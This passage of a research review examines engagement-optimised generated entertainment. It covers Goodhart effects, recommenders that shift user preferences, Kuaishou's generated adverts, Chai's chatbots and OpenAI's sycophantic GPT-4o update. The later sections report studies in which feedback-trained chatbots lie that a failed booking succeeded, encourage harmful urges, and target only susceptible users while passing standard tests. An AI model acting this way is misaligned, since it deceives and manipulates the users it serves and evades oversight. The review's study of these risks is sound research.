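The threshold is 1 only because value and temptation vary equally. If the standard deviation of temptation is s times that of value, the threshold becomes 1/s². With s = 2, search does harm when c exceeds 0.25. A generator might well increase s, because it can push suspense, faces and pacing further than human writers, who have tastes and reputations to protect. Making scenes more gripping might also be easier than making them better.

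Unlike recommendation, generation can tailor every candidate to the viewer from the start and build each batch on the scores of the last. The number of candidates alone does not make generation more dangerous. The largest catalogues already hold hundreds of millions of items, and the best of 100 million would score about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. A service that generated a hundred versions of a scene would have far fewer to choose from.

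Bell curves also make extreme candidates very rare, but extreme temptation may be more common than they imply. Suppose instead that one candidate in 10,000 has a temptation of 10, and that c is 0.5. A batch of 100 will almost never contain such a candidate, and expected welfare is still about 0.8. A batch of a million will contain about a hundred, and the system will pick the one with the highest value, about 2.5. Welfare is then 2.5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5. A company that tested the system on small batches would see a benefit and then do harm when it searched larger ones.

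A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If temptation has heavy tails and value does not, a larger share of the winner's total comes from temptation as the system searches more, and search eventually does harm for any c above 0. If only value has heavy tails, search helps because it finds exceptionally good entertainment. If both have the same heavy tails, the formula (1 − c)P/2 still gives the average, but individual winners can be far from it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when two heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. With c = 1, about half the winners would therefore be superb and the other half awful.

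These are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies generative models trained against a learned score and proves that for some scores with heavy-tailed errors, maximising the score drives the true value to zero, while in other cases the true value keeps growing despite some error.

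The example also assumes that value and temptation are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and shows that the relationship between the goal and the error can matter as much as the tails. In one case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, so optimisation drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This would happen in entertainment if the most compulsive scenes were also the emptiest, whereas the viewer would do better if the most compulsive scenes were the best ones.

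### Systems that change what viewers want

So far Dana's tastes have stayed the same. But months of viewing may change what she wants, and a system that maximises engagement scores higher if her new tastes are easier to satisfy.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that a company scores on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The researchers call an incentive to change users "present" if changing them would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method allows the recommender to learn this, and "pursued" if the recommender changes them. Many recommenders have the incentive but cannot discover it, because their training rewards only the next click.

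A seemingly harmless change in training can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a game where a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the learner half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, giving up present reward for more later, although their objective had not changed.

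They found a similar effect in a toy news recommender. Simulated readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and they returned more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender made accurate predictions sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience. The recommender's score improves when unpredictable readers leave, which complicates the argument that users discipline a service by leaving it. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can increase it. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

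A company makes a similar selection by hand when it runs many versions of a product and keeps those with the best retention. Even if each version is designed to optimize only for the next click, the company could still end up with the one that changes its users most.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. They define user tampering as possible when the system can raise its reward by changing the user's opinions or interests. The system exploits this if it makes recommendations that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not change the user.

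The simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a system that recommended 30 articles to each from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever the system showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, that user became more likely to click on articles from their own side. With a left-wing user, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. It spent the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, and the second half showing left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use either strategy on the centrist.

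A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. The manipulation therefore gained the system very little, yet training repeatedly arrived at it. But Kasirzadeh and Evans had built the polarising effect into the simulation, and their system had three possible actions and five users to learn about. The simulation shows that standard training can find a manipulative strategy when one exists, but not how often one exists for real viewers. For Dana, the equivalent would be a week of episodes that she likes less but that leave her keener on the following week's.

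A generator has many more ways to act than a system with three news sources. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that its operators can also steer it in words, through standing instructions, task-specific prompts and examples of good output. With more options, some way of changing a viewer's tastes is more likely to exist, but it may also be harder to find by trial and error, since each attempt takes an evening of the viewer's time.

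### Measuring unwanted change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new system. They then compare the simulated preferences with two baselines they regard as fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and "natural" preferences, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that shows items at random.

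They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences gradually shift towards ones that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see. A system that maximised long-term engagement drove most of these users towards the same tastes. The researchers then trained a second system to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how well each chosen item matched the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

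| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

With the engagement objective, users ended up choosing items that their earlier selves would have rated slightly worse than nothing. The second system's higher sum is unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The 30% fall in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this fall slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on advertising.

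These figures were calculated with perfect knowledge of the simulated users. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the two systems correctly but overestimated the harmful, engagement-only one, giving it a sum of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

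Generated entertainment makes the comparison with natural preferences harder. A random recommender draws from a catalogue, but a random story is much harder to define because a generator's output depends on its prompt. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has the same difficulty. It proposes limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences, in total and in any one step, relative to a baseline system, and it accepts that the right baseline depends on culture and the person's stage of development. The later section on objectives discusses whether penalties of this kind are practical.

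### Good art changes tastes too

Learning to love slow films or difficult music is also a preference shift, and few people would want a service to prevent it. Krueger and colleagues want to remove the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same, and they don't object to changes that result from good arguments or evidence.

It is difficult to write an objective that can tell the two kinds of change apart. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man called Bob. Bob currently gives a score of 10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. If he comes to believe the theories, he will give 100 to seeing more of them and −100 to seeing none. Over two steps, converting Bob yields −100 + 100 = 0, while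 leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it looks three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she gets a nudge to exercise where Bob got conspiracy theories. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she starts exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no general rule that uses only the numbers can recommend one without the other. Likewise, a demanding film that gets Dana interested in a new genre could produce the same scores as a series that leaves her bored by anything without a cliffhanger.

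One paper compares eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each definition fails in at least some cases.

| Definition | What the system maximises | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Satisfaction with the whole period, by the person's preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
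| Initial reward | Satisfaction by the preferences the person started with | The system can block a real change of mind, or pursue an old goal that now makes the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | The system cannot help anyone improve on that path, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, with no departure from the natural path | Often the system can do almost nothing |
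| Myopic reward | Satisfaction with the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick, and the system may still move the person away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

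The case against serving a person's initial preferences is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he now scores every day at −10. Similarly, a service that held Dana to the tastes she listed when she signed up might keep making murder stories set in fishing ports long after she had tired of them.

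Neither a short nor a long planning horizon solves the problem. A short horizon keeps the system from learning slow ways to influence users and leaves less time for that influence to increase engagement, but it also leaves out delayed harms. In a model of clickbait, a system that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for users' loss of trust. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But with a long enough horizon, influencing users becomes worthwhile for the system whenever it makes them, on average, easier to satisfy.

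Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either take only clearly beneficial actions, and risk doing very little, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose tastes change.

### Estimating the missing quantities

Some quantities in the models can't be estimated from viewing time alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the ones in their model. For example, a company could ask Dana how many clips she had wanted to watch. If she had wanted five and watched eight, then p/(1 − p) is 3 and p is 0.75. The number of unwanted clips helps to diagnose a problem but makes a poor objective, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

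The company could also insert a pause between clips. Viewers who still want to watch will continue, while those watching only on impulse will often leave, so many departures after the pause are a sign of moreish content. The company can also count visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that the content has become harder to stop watching but less valuable. Offering a menu at the pause may weaken the test. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the viewer's impulsive side, ten together have a 65% chance.

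Ratings after each session are useful, but a company can easily misread them. In the version of Dana's app with q = 0.8 and p = 0.75, the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues give an average value of 1.7 for her eight-clip sessions and 3.7 for her sixteen-clip sessions, because long sessions tend to happen on evenings when she really wants to watch. The company might conclude that longer sessions are better for her, even though the change that lengthened her sessions reduced their average value from 5 to 2. To see the loss, it would have to compare ratings between the two versions in an A/B test.

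Estimating c in the search example requires measuring what people enjoy separately from what they feel driven to repeat, which a trial of AI companions described later in this reference attempts. The shape of the tails can be learned only through supervised tests that search as widely as the finished product will, because rare candidates do not appear in small batches. Experiments are also needed to find out whether a generator trained on reactions would find manipulative strategies, and simulated training has already produced some, as the next section explains. It is harder to establish how much real viewers' preferences shift. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Doing so would require comparing people who use the system with people who do not, over months.

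No amount of data would settle all of the disagreement. The eight definitions conflict even though Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of what each version of a person wants and how one version turns into another. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that a system should follow some changes and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. If Dana now prefers cliffhangers, it matters whether she decided this after trying other kinds of story or the service stopped making anything else.

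## Experiments with generators trained on users' reactions

Companies have already trained generators on their users' behaviour. The published cases are adverts and chatbots, and in each the response the company wanted increased. None of the companies reported whether users were better off. Evidence about side effects comes mainly from an update that OpenAI withdrew within days and from experiments on simulated users.

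### Kuaishou's generated adverts

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, runs the nearest thing to a working version of the loop. Its engineers, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system that predicts what a user would respond to, makes a video advert to match, and trains on the response. It has five steps:

1. An encoder represents every existing video twice, once for its content (subjects and topics) and once for its creative style (look, rhythm and atmosphere). It compresses each representation into four codes, each with 8,192 possible values. The first code gives a rough position and the next three refine it.
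2. A recommendation model takes a user's profile and history and predicts the codes of the video that would suit this user next. An ordinary generative recommender would use the codes to look up an existing video.
3. A script model turns the predicted codes, along with facts about the product, into instructions for each shot, including the scene, the camera movement and the pace. It learned to do this from scripts that Google's Gemini model had written for existing videos.
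4. Three software agents, all running on the same language model, make the video. One plans the storyboard, one adds speech and music, and one adds subtitles, effects and the invitation to buy. They can revise the result up to twice.
5. Users' responses go back into the training of all these models except the encoder.

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model produces several candidates for the same request, and training makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a candidate is

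reward = F − λ₁ × max(0, M₀ − M) − λ₂ × max(0, Q₀ − Q)

- F is user feedback. It combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with the responses that Kuaishou's ranking models predict, because real responses are rare and arrive late.
- M is the interest match, or how closely the script and the finished video fit the predicted codes.
- Q is the quality of the picture, sound and effects.
- M₀ and Q₀ are minimum scores. For the video agents, the engineers set them 1.1 standard deviations above the average before reinforcement learning.
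- λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties for each unit by which a candidate misses a minimum. The training software adjusts them according to how far candidates fall short.

User feedback is thus the goal, and interest match and quality are constraints. Suppose that both minimums are 1 and both penalties are 2. A plain advert with F = 3 that meets both minimums scores 3. A more provocative one with F = 4, M = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 scores higher, at 4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 3.4. If the penalties rise to 4, its score falls to 2.8, below that of the plain advert. More clicks always raise an advert's score, but better quality raises it only up to the minimum.

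The formula has no term for the viewer's wellbeing. The interest match compares the video with codes that the recommendation model predicted from clicks, watch time and purchases, so it doesn't measure wellbeing either. A developer could add a wellbeing score as another constraint, which a later section discusses.

### What the adverts earned

Predicting a user's codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making a video takes about three minutes, so Kuaishou makes the adverts in advance and stores them under their codes. A user whose predicted codes match a stored advert in both content and style gets that advert at once. If only the content matches, the user still gets the stored advert, and the system puts the missing style in a queue. If no stored advert matches the content, the user gets the nearest one available.

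Everyone with the same predicted codes can therefore see the same video, and the person whose habits prompted a new advert may never see it. In effect, Kuaishou adds videos to a shared catalogue to suit its audience, which stops short of generating one for each viewer. Sharing also spreads the cost of each video over many viewers, as it did in Sora's feed.

The engineers ran A/B tests on Kuaishou's advertising platform and measured revenue. The older pipeline in the table retrieves and ranks adverts in the conventional way.

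| System | Ad revenue compared with the older pipeline | Ad revenue compared with the generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender choosing existing adverts | +3.53% | – |
| The same, with separate content and style codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system with generated adverts | +5.46% | +1.87% |

Better codes account for almost half of the 1.87% gain, though Cheng and colleagues credit all of it to generation. The full system earned about 1% more than a recommender that uses the same codes to choose existing adverts (1.0187 / 1.0090 = 1.0096). Generation may not account for all of that 1% either, because the full system's reward training also covers the recommendation model. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

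An extra 1% is a lot of money for a large platform, but it falls far short of the much more powerful optimiser that Karpathy expects. Adverts may understate what the method could do, because the product is fixed, the video is short, and most viewers get something from the store. A drama generator would have more freedom, but it would also have to hold a story together for fifty minutes, which Kuaishou did not attempt.

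Revenue is also weak evidence of whether viewers were glad to see the adverts, since a parent who bought a useful pushchair and one who regretted the purchase would have counted equally. The engineers also ran a blind comparison with 20 people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients. The participants preferred the agents' videos in 53% of comparisons and those from a fixed production workflow in 34%. This is evidence that the videos were well made, but it doesn't show whether viewers were glad to see them.

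Adverts are a natural place to start because a company can measure their results in money. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier system for writing advert text, built by Meta's employees. They trained a reward model, used it to train a model called AdLlama, and ran A/B tests of AdLlama.

### How much tailoring adds

Kuaishou's figures combine the effects of prediction, generation and training. An experiment on WhatsApp comes closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports that Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor divided more than 21,000 customers of an Indian retailer into three groups. The first received a video in which an AI-generated presenter delivered a script based on the customer's past purchases. The second received a personalised image with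 text, and the third a generic video.

Click-through rates for the tailored videos were 9.4% higher than for the personalised images and 6.5% higher than for the generic video. The second comparison is more useful because both groups got a video. Zaino's article does not make clear whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of people had clicked on the generic video, the rate for the tailored videos would be 10.65% with a relative increase and 16.5% with an increase in percentage points.

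Each customer saw one advert, so the clicks may partly reflect the novelty of being addressed by name in a video. Someone who watches a generated drama every night would soon get used to that. The retailer's marketing team also controlled the message throughout, and nobody trained the generator on the clicks.

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would revise its adverts for each viewer after every showing. If a viewer swiped away early, the next advert would open faster. Over several weeks, a series of adverts for an espresso machine might begin with the rush of a weekday morning, move on to a cosy routine at home and end with a push to buy. These are demonstrations of how the system could work, and Xu and colleagues did not test them on real viewers' responses.

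They did test whether current models can tailor a video at all. They ran one test on standalone adverts and another on adverts placed inside another video, each with a separate set of 50 users. For each user, they chose five products and generated adverts with and without the user's history. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 10.

| What the AI judge scored | Standalone advert: generic | Standalone advert: tailored | Advert inside another video: generic | Advert inside another video: tailored |
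|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's preferred style | 1.77 | 7.12 | 3.97 | 8.56 |
| Fit with the user's preferred content | 1.52 | 5.09 | 2.24 | 8.32 |
| Accuracy about the product | 8.48 | 8.58 | 9.58 | 7.89 |
| Variety among one user's adverts | 7.10 | 6.57 | 9.64 | 2.80 |

The judge rated the tailored adverts as a much better fit for the users' histories, but the adverts' variety fell sharply when they had to blend into another video. Part of that drop came from the design, because all five of a user's tailored adverts had to suit the same host video. Even so, the result suggests a risk for entertainment, where a generator that fits Dana's history ever more closely could give her the same fishing port every night and score well on fit each time.

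Tailoring can also go wrong, as in one case where the system added shapes like Nike's logo to an Adidas advert because the user was interested in Nike. Xu and colleagues list loss of user autonomy among the risks, because a system that learns which approach works on each person may influence them unduly.

### Stories rewritten for one reader

Two experiments with fiction are closer to Dana's evening, although both are small and use text. In *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026), ten readers compared passages from eight books with two kinds of rewrite. Changing only the style to suit the reader raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51. Adding scene description, emotion and character detail to suit the reader raised it to 4.27, 24.5% above the score for the original passages, with a small loss of coherence and faithfulness to the source.

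The larger gain might come from tailoring, or readers in general might prefer a richer passage. A comparison group given rewrites meant for other readers would have distinguished between these explanations, but the pilot didn't include one.

Cui and colleagues then trained a rewriting model. They used Gemini to turn the Goodreads reviews of 780 readers into profiles of what each reader likes in plot, characters, language, setting and theme. Gemini also wrote five versions of each chapter for different profiles. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings of these versions to predict how well a passage would satisfy a given reader. They used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for passages much longer or shorter than the original.

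The writer model with this extra training beat the one without it in about 80% of comparisons on the satisfaction measure. Its average score on PerSE, an evaluator not used in the training, rose only from 7.59 to 7.78. A small but consistent improvement could produce both results, because the win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win. But a model trained to score well on one measure will often do best on that measure, so a company that tested its generator only on its own reward model could easily overestimate the benefit to readers.

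*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) tailored stories to a reader without further training. The system builds a simulated reader from a person's past ratings and reviews, and the simulated reader writes three to five criteria for a good story. The simulated reader then criticises a draft against those criteria, a second model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

Fourteen graduate students each ranked four sets of three stories. The system's stories, which used criteria personal to each reader, had an average rank of 1.35, where 1 is best. Stories revised against general standards of good writing averaged 1.98, and stories from a model given only the reader's history averaged 2.67. Personal criteria therefore helped, but revising a story without personal data worked better than giving the model the reader's history and leaving the story unrevised. A service that wants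 a viewer to enjoy a story more might gain as much from revising it as from learning more about the viewer.

Both experiments collected readers' opinions but did not measure how long people read or whether they came back. Ueda and Takayanagi cite an earlier study, MirrorStories, in which stories became more engaging when they included readers' own attributes, such as name and age. Tailoring has produced modest gains in measured behaviour, which come from adverts, and larger gains in what a few readers reported straight after reading.

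### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

The largest reported effects on behaviour come from chatbots. Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Each reply is generated for one user, which makes the app a form of bespoke generation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the chatbot more engaging, guided by what people did in the app.

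The researchers started with a language model tuned on novels, because tuning it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on records of past conversations. A record counted as a success if the user sent enough further messages after a reply, and could count as a failure if the user stopped talking or pressed the button for a different reply. In the live app, the chatbot generated four replies to every message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

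This is the search process from the theory section, with four drafts as the candidates. As expected, raising the number of drafts from four to 16 lengthened conversations by another 14%. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement, while making the model ten times larger added about five. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a better-designed rival may struggle to match. The researchers kept to four drafts because of cost and delay, but neither limit will protect users once computing is cheaper.

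According to the paper's summary, average conversation length increased by up to 70%, but the individual results in the text reach only about 54%. In a separate 30-day test, the researchers assigned new users to different reward models, with at least 10,000 people in each group. The table shows the changes compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
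|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one that avoided replies people rejected barely lengthened conversations but had about twice the effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two is fairly clear, but the difference between the last two might be due to chance.

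This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that longer sessions can be a poor sign of value. Pressing a button to reject a reply is a more deliberate act than failing to leave. A simpler explanation is that bad replies drive people away, so filtering them out keeps people in the conversation. The app's star ratings support this second explanation. A reward model trained to avoid one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, but one trained to aim for the top rating of four stars had no clear effect. For Dana, the equivalent would be a service that learned from the scenes she asked it to change and gave less weight to the ones she sat through.

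Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often, and they treated engagement and entertainment as a single goal. They did not ask users about sleep, loneliness or whether the time had been well spent. Their experiment is good evidence only that a company can use people's reactions to make generated fiction that keeps them engaged for longer.

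### Chatbots trained for approval

Training a model on users' expressions of approval causes different problems from training it on their continued use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained with a reward model that predicted how likely a user was to give a reply a "Love" reaction. The developers gave this prediction a moderate weight in one version and a heavy weight in another, then compared both with the original in an A/B test on real users.

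Love reactions increased, especially with the heavier weight, and the chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. The more heavily weighted version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye. Chai's objective had made conversations longer and this one cut some short, but neither developer had decided how long a good conversation should be. A drama service trained on applause might likewise give Dana a string of happy endings and finish early, which would help her sleep even though the service wasn't trained to do that.

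OpenAI ran into a more serious form of the problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

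The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse. Since several things changed at once, the episode cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI initially explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

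Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not have caught the fault, because it measured approval and the model was winning approval in the wrong way. An entertainment company that used watch time both to train a generator and to test it would miss the same kind of fault. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. Its account includes no measurement of whether users were harmed in those few days.

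### Manipulation aimed at a few people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on feedback can produce a system that manipulates only the people who are open to it. This is harder to notice than a system that flatters everyone, which will attract complaints.

They started with a version of Meta's Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their scenarios. A second language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the first model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

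- Users who described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket could not see that the booking system had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users who were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
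- Users who asked political questions liked agreement. The chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning they would rate harmful encouragement well, while the rest rated it badly. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from background information in the conversation. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else.

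Such a pattern would barely show up in averages. If 2% of users each lost five points on a ten-point wellbeing scale, the average across all users would fall by 0.1. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also gave little sign of it, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same after training as before.

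The obvious remedies were also disappointing. Adding safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one. A drama service that banned cliffhangers might similarly end up with a subtler way of keeping Dana watching.

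Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A generator's explanation that a second murder would be good for Dana is therefore weak evidence that it would be.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the ones who rewarded bad advice. It shows that models can learn through training to identify such people if they exist and reveal themselves, but not how many there are or how strongly they would respond. Williams and colleagues argue that even a tiny share would be enough. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human participants' approval misled them about factual and coding answers. In the main study, the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2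 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, training over as many as ten steps of conversation was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two, so the slow influence that theorists worry about did not emerge here.

### Practising on simulated audiences

The most similar later experiment, in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), used a different design and had a more mixed result. Two small language models wrote social media posts about news stories, and another model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of posts. The researchers trained each writing model on the winning posts and, in one version, also on the audience's stated reasons.

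With both kinds of training data, posts from the model Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Posts from the second model, Llama, won 52.4% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. For both models, the share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose slightly but stayed below 2%. Competing for an audience can make a generator less truthful, but the effect depends on the model and how much disinformation it produced before training. El and Zou did not check whether the models targeted susceptible individuals, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts that part of the earlier finding.

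They checked one of their results with real people. In a separate task, Llama had learned to write product descriptions that a simulated audience preferred. Human participants compared these with the untrained model's descriptions and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Skills that a generator learns from simulated people can therefore work on real ones, at least for short product descriptions.

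As the theory section explained, a generator can try out only one evening at a time on a real viewer. A good simulation of the viewer would remove that limit. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a step toward one, a model that uses a person's last 150 interactions to predict how they would react to a new item. The researchers drew the training examples from a platform's records of 2.5 million users and 636 million reactions, and they intend the model for use in reinforcement learning.

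A developer could use such a model to test a thousand endings on a simulated Dana before she gets home. It might predict quite accurately whether a second murder would keep her watching, but it could predict whether she would regret it the next morning only if its training data included viewers' answers to that question.

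## Field experiments on recommended feeds

Platforms have run randomised experiments on real users for more than a decade, though on feeds that choose from existing content. These experiments show how optimising a feed for engagement changes people's use of a service and, less often, whether people want the result. Companies ran most of the experiments and have published only some of the findings. Several of the most useful findings became public through leaked documents.

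### Engagement ranking and time spent

The most direct way to test engagement ranking is to give some users a feed that shows the newest posts first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several of those platforms had kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. These users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep coming back.

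The published figures all show lower use. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, a switch to a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter set up a chronological holdout group in 2016, and its members later saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

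The ordinary feed in these comparisons also used quality filters and many other ranking factors, so engagement predictions may not account for the whole difference. The tests show that ranking has a large effect on how much people use a service, but not whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see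 posts like it.

The differences were mostly small. Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations, and on a bell curve a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average person past about 4% of the others. Participants wanted the engagement-ranked posts slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political posts they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18. Engagement ranking also made readers angrier (by 0.27) and happier (by 0.12), so it seems to have favoured emotional posts in general.

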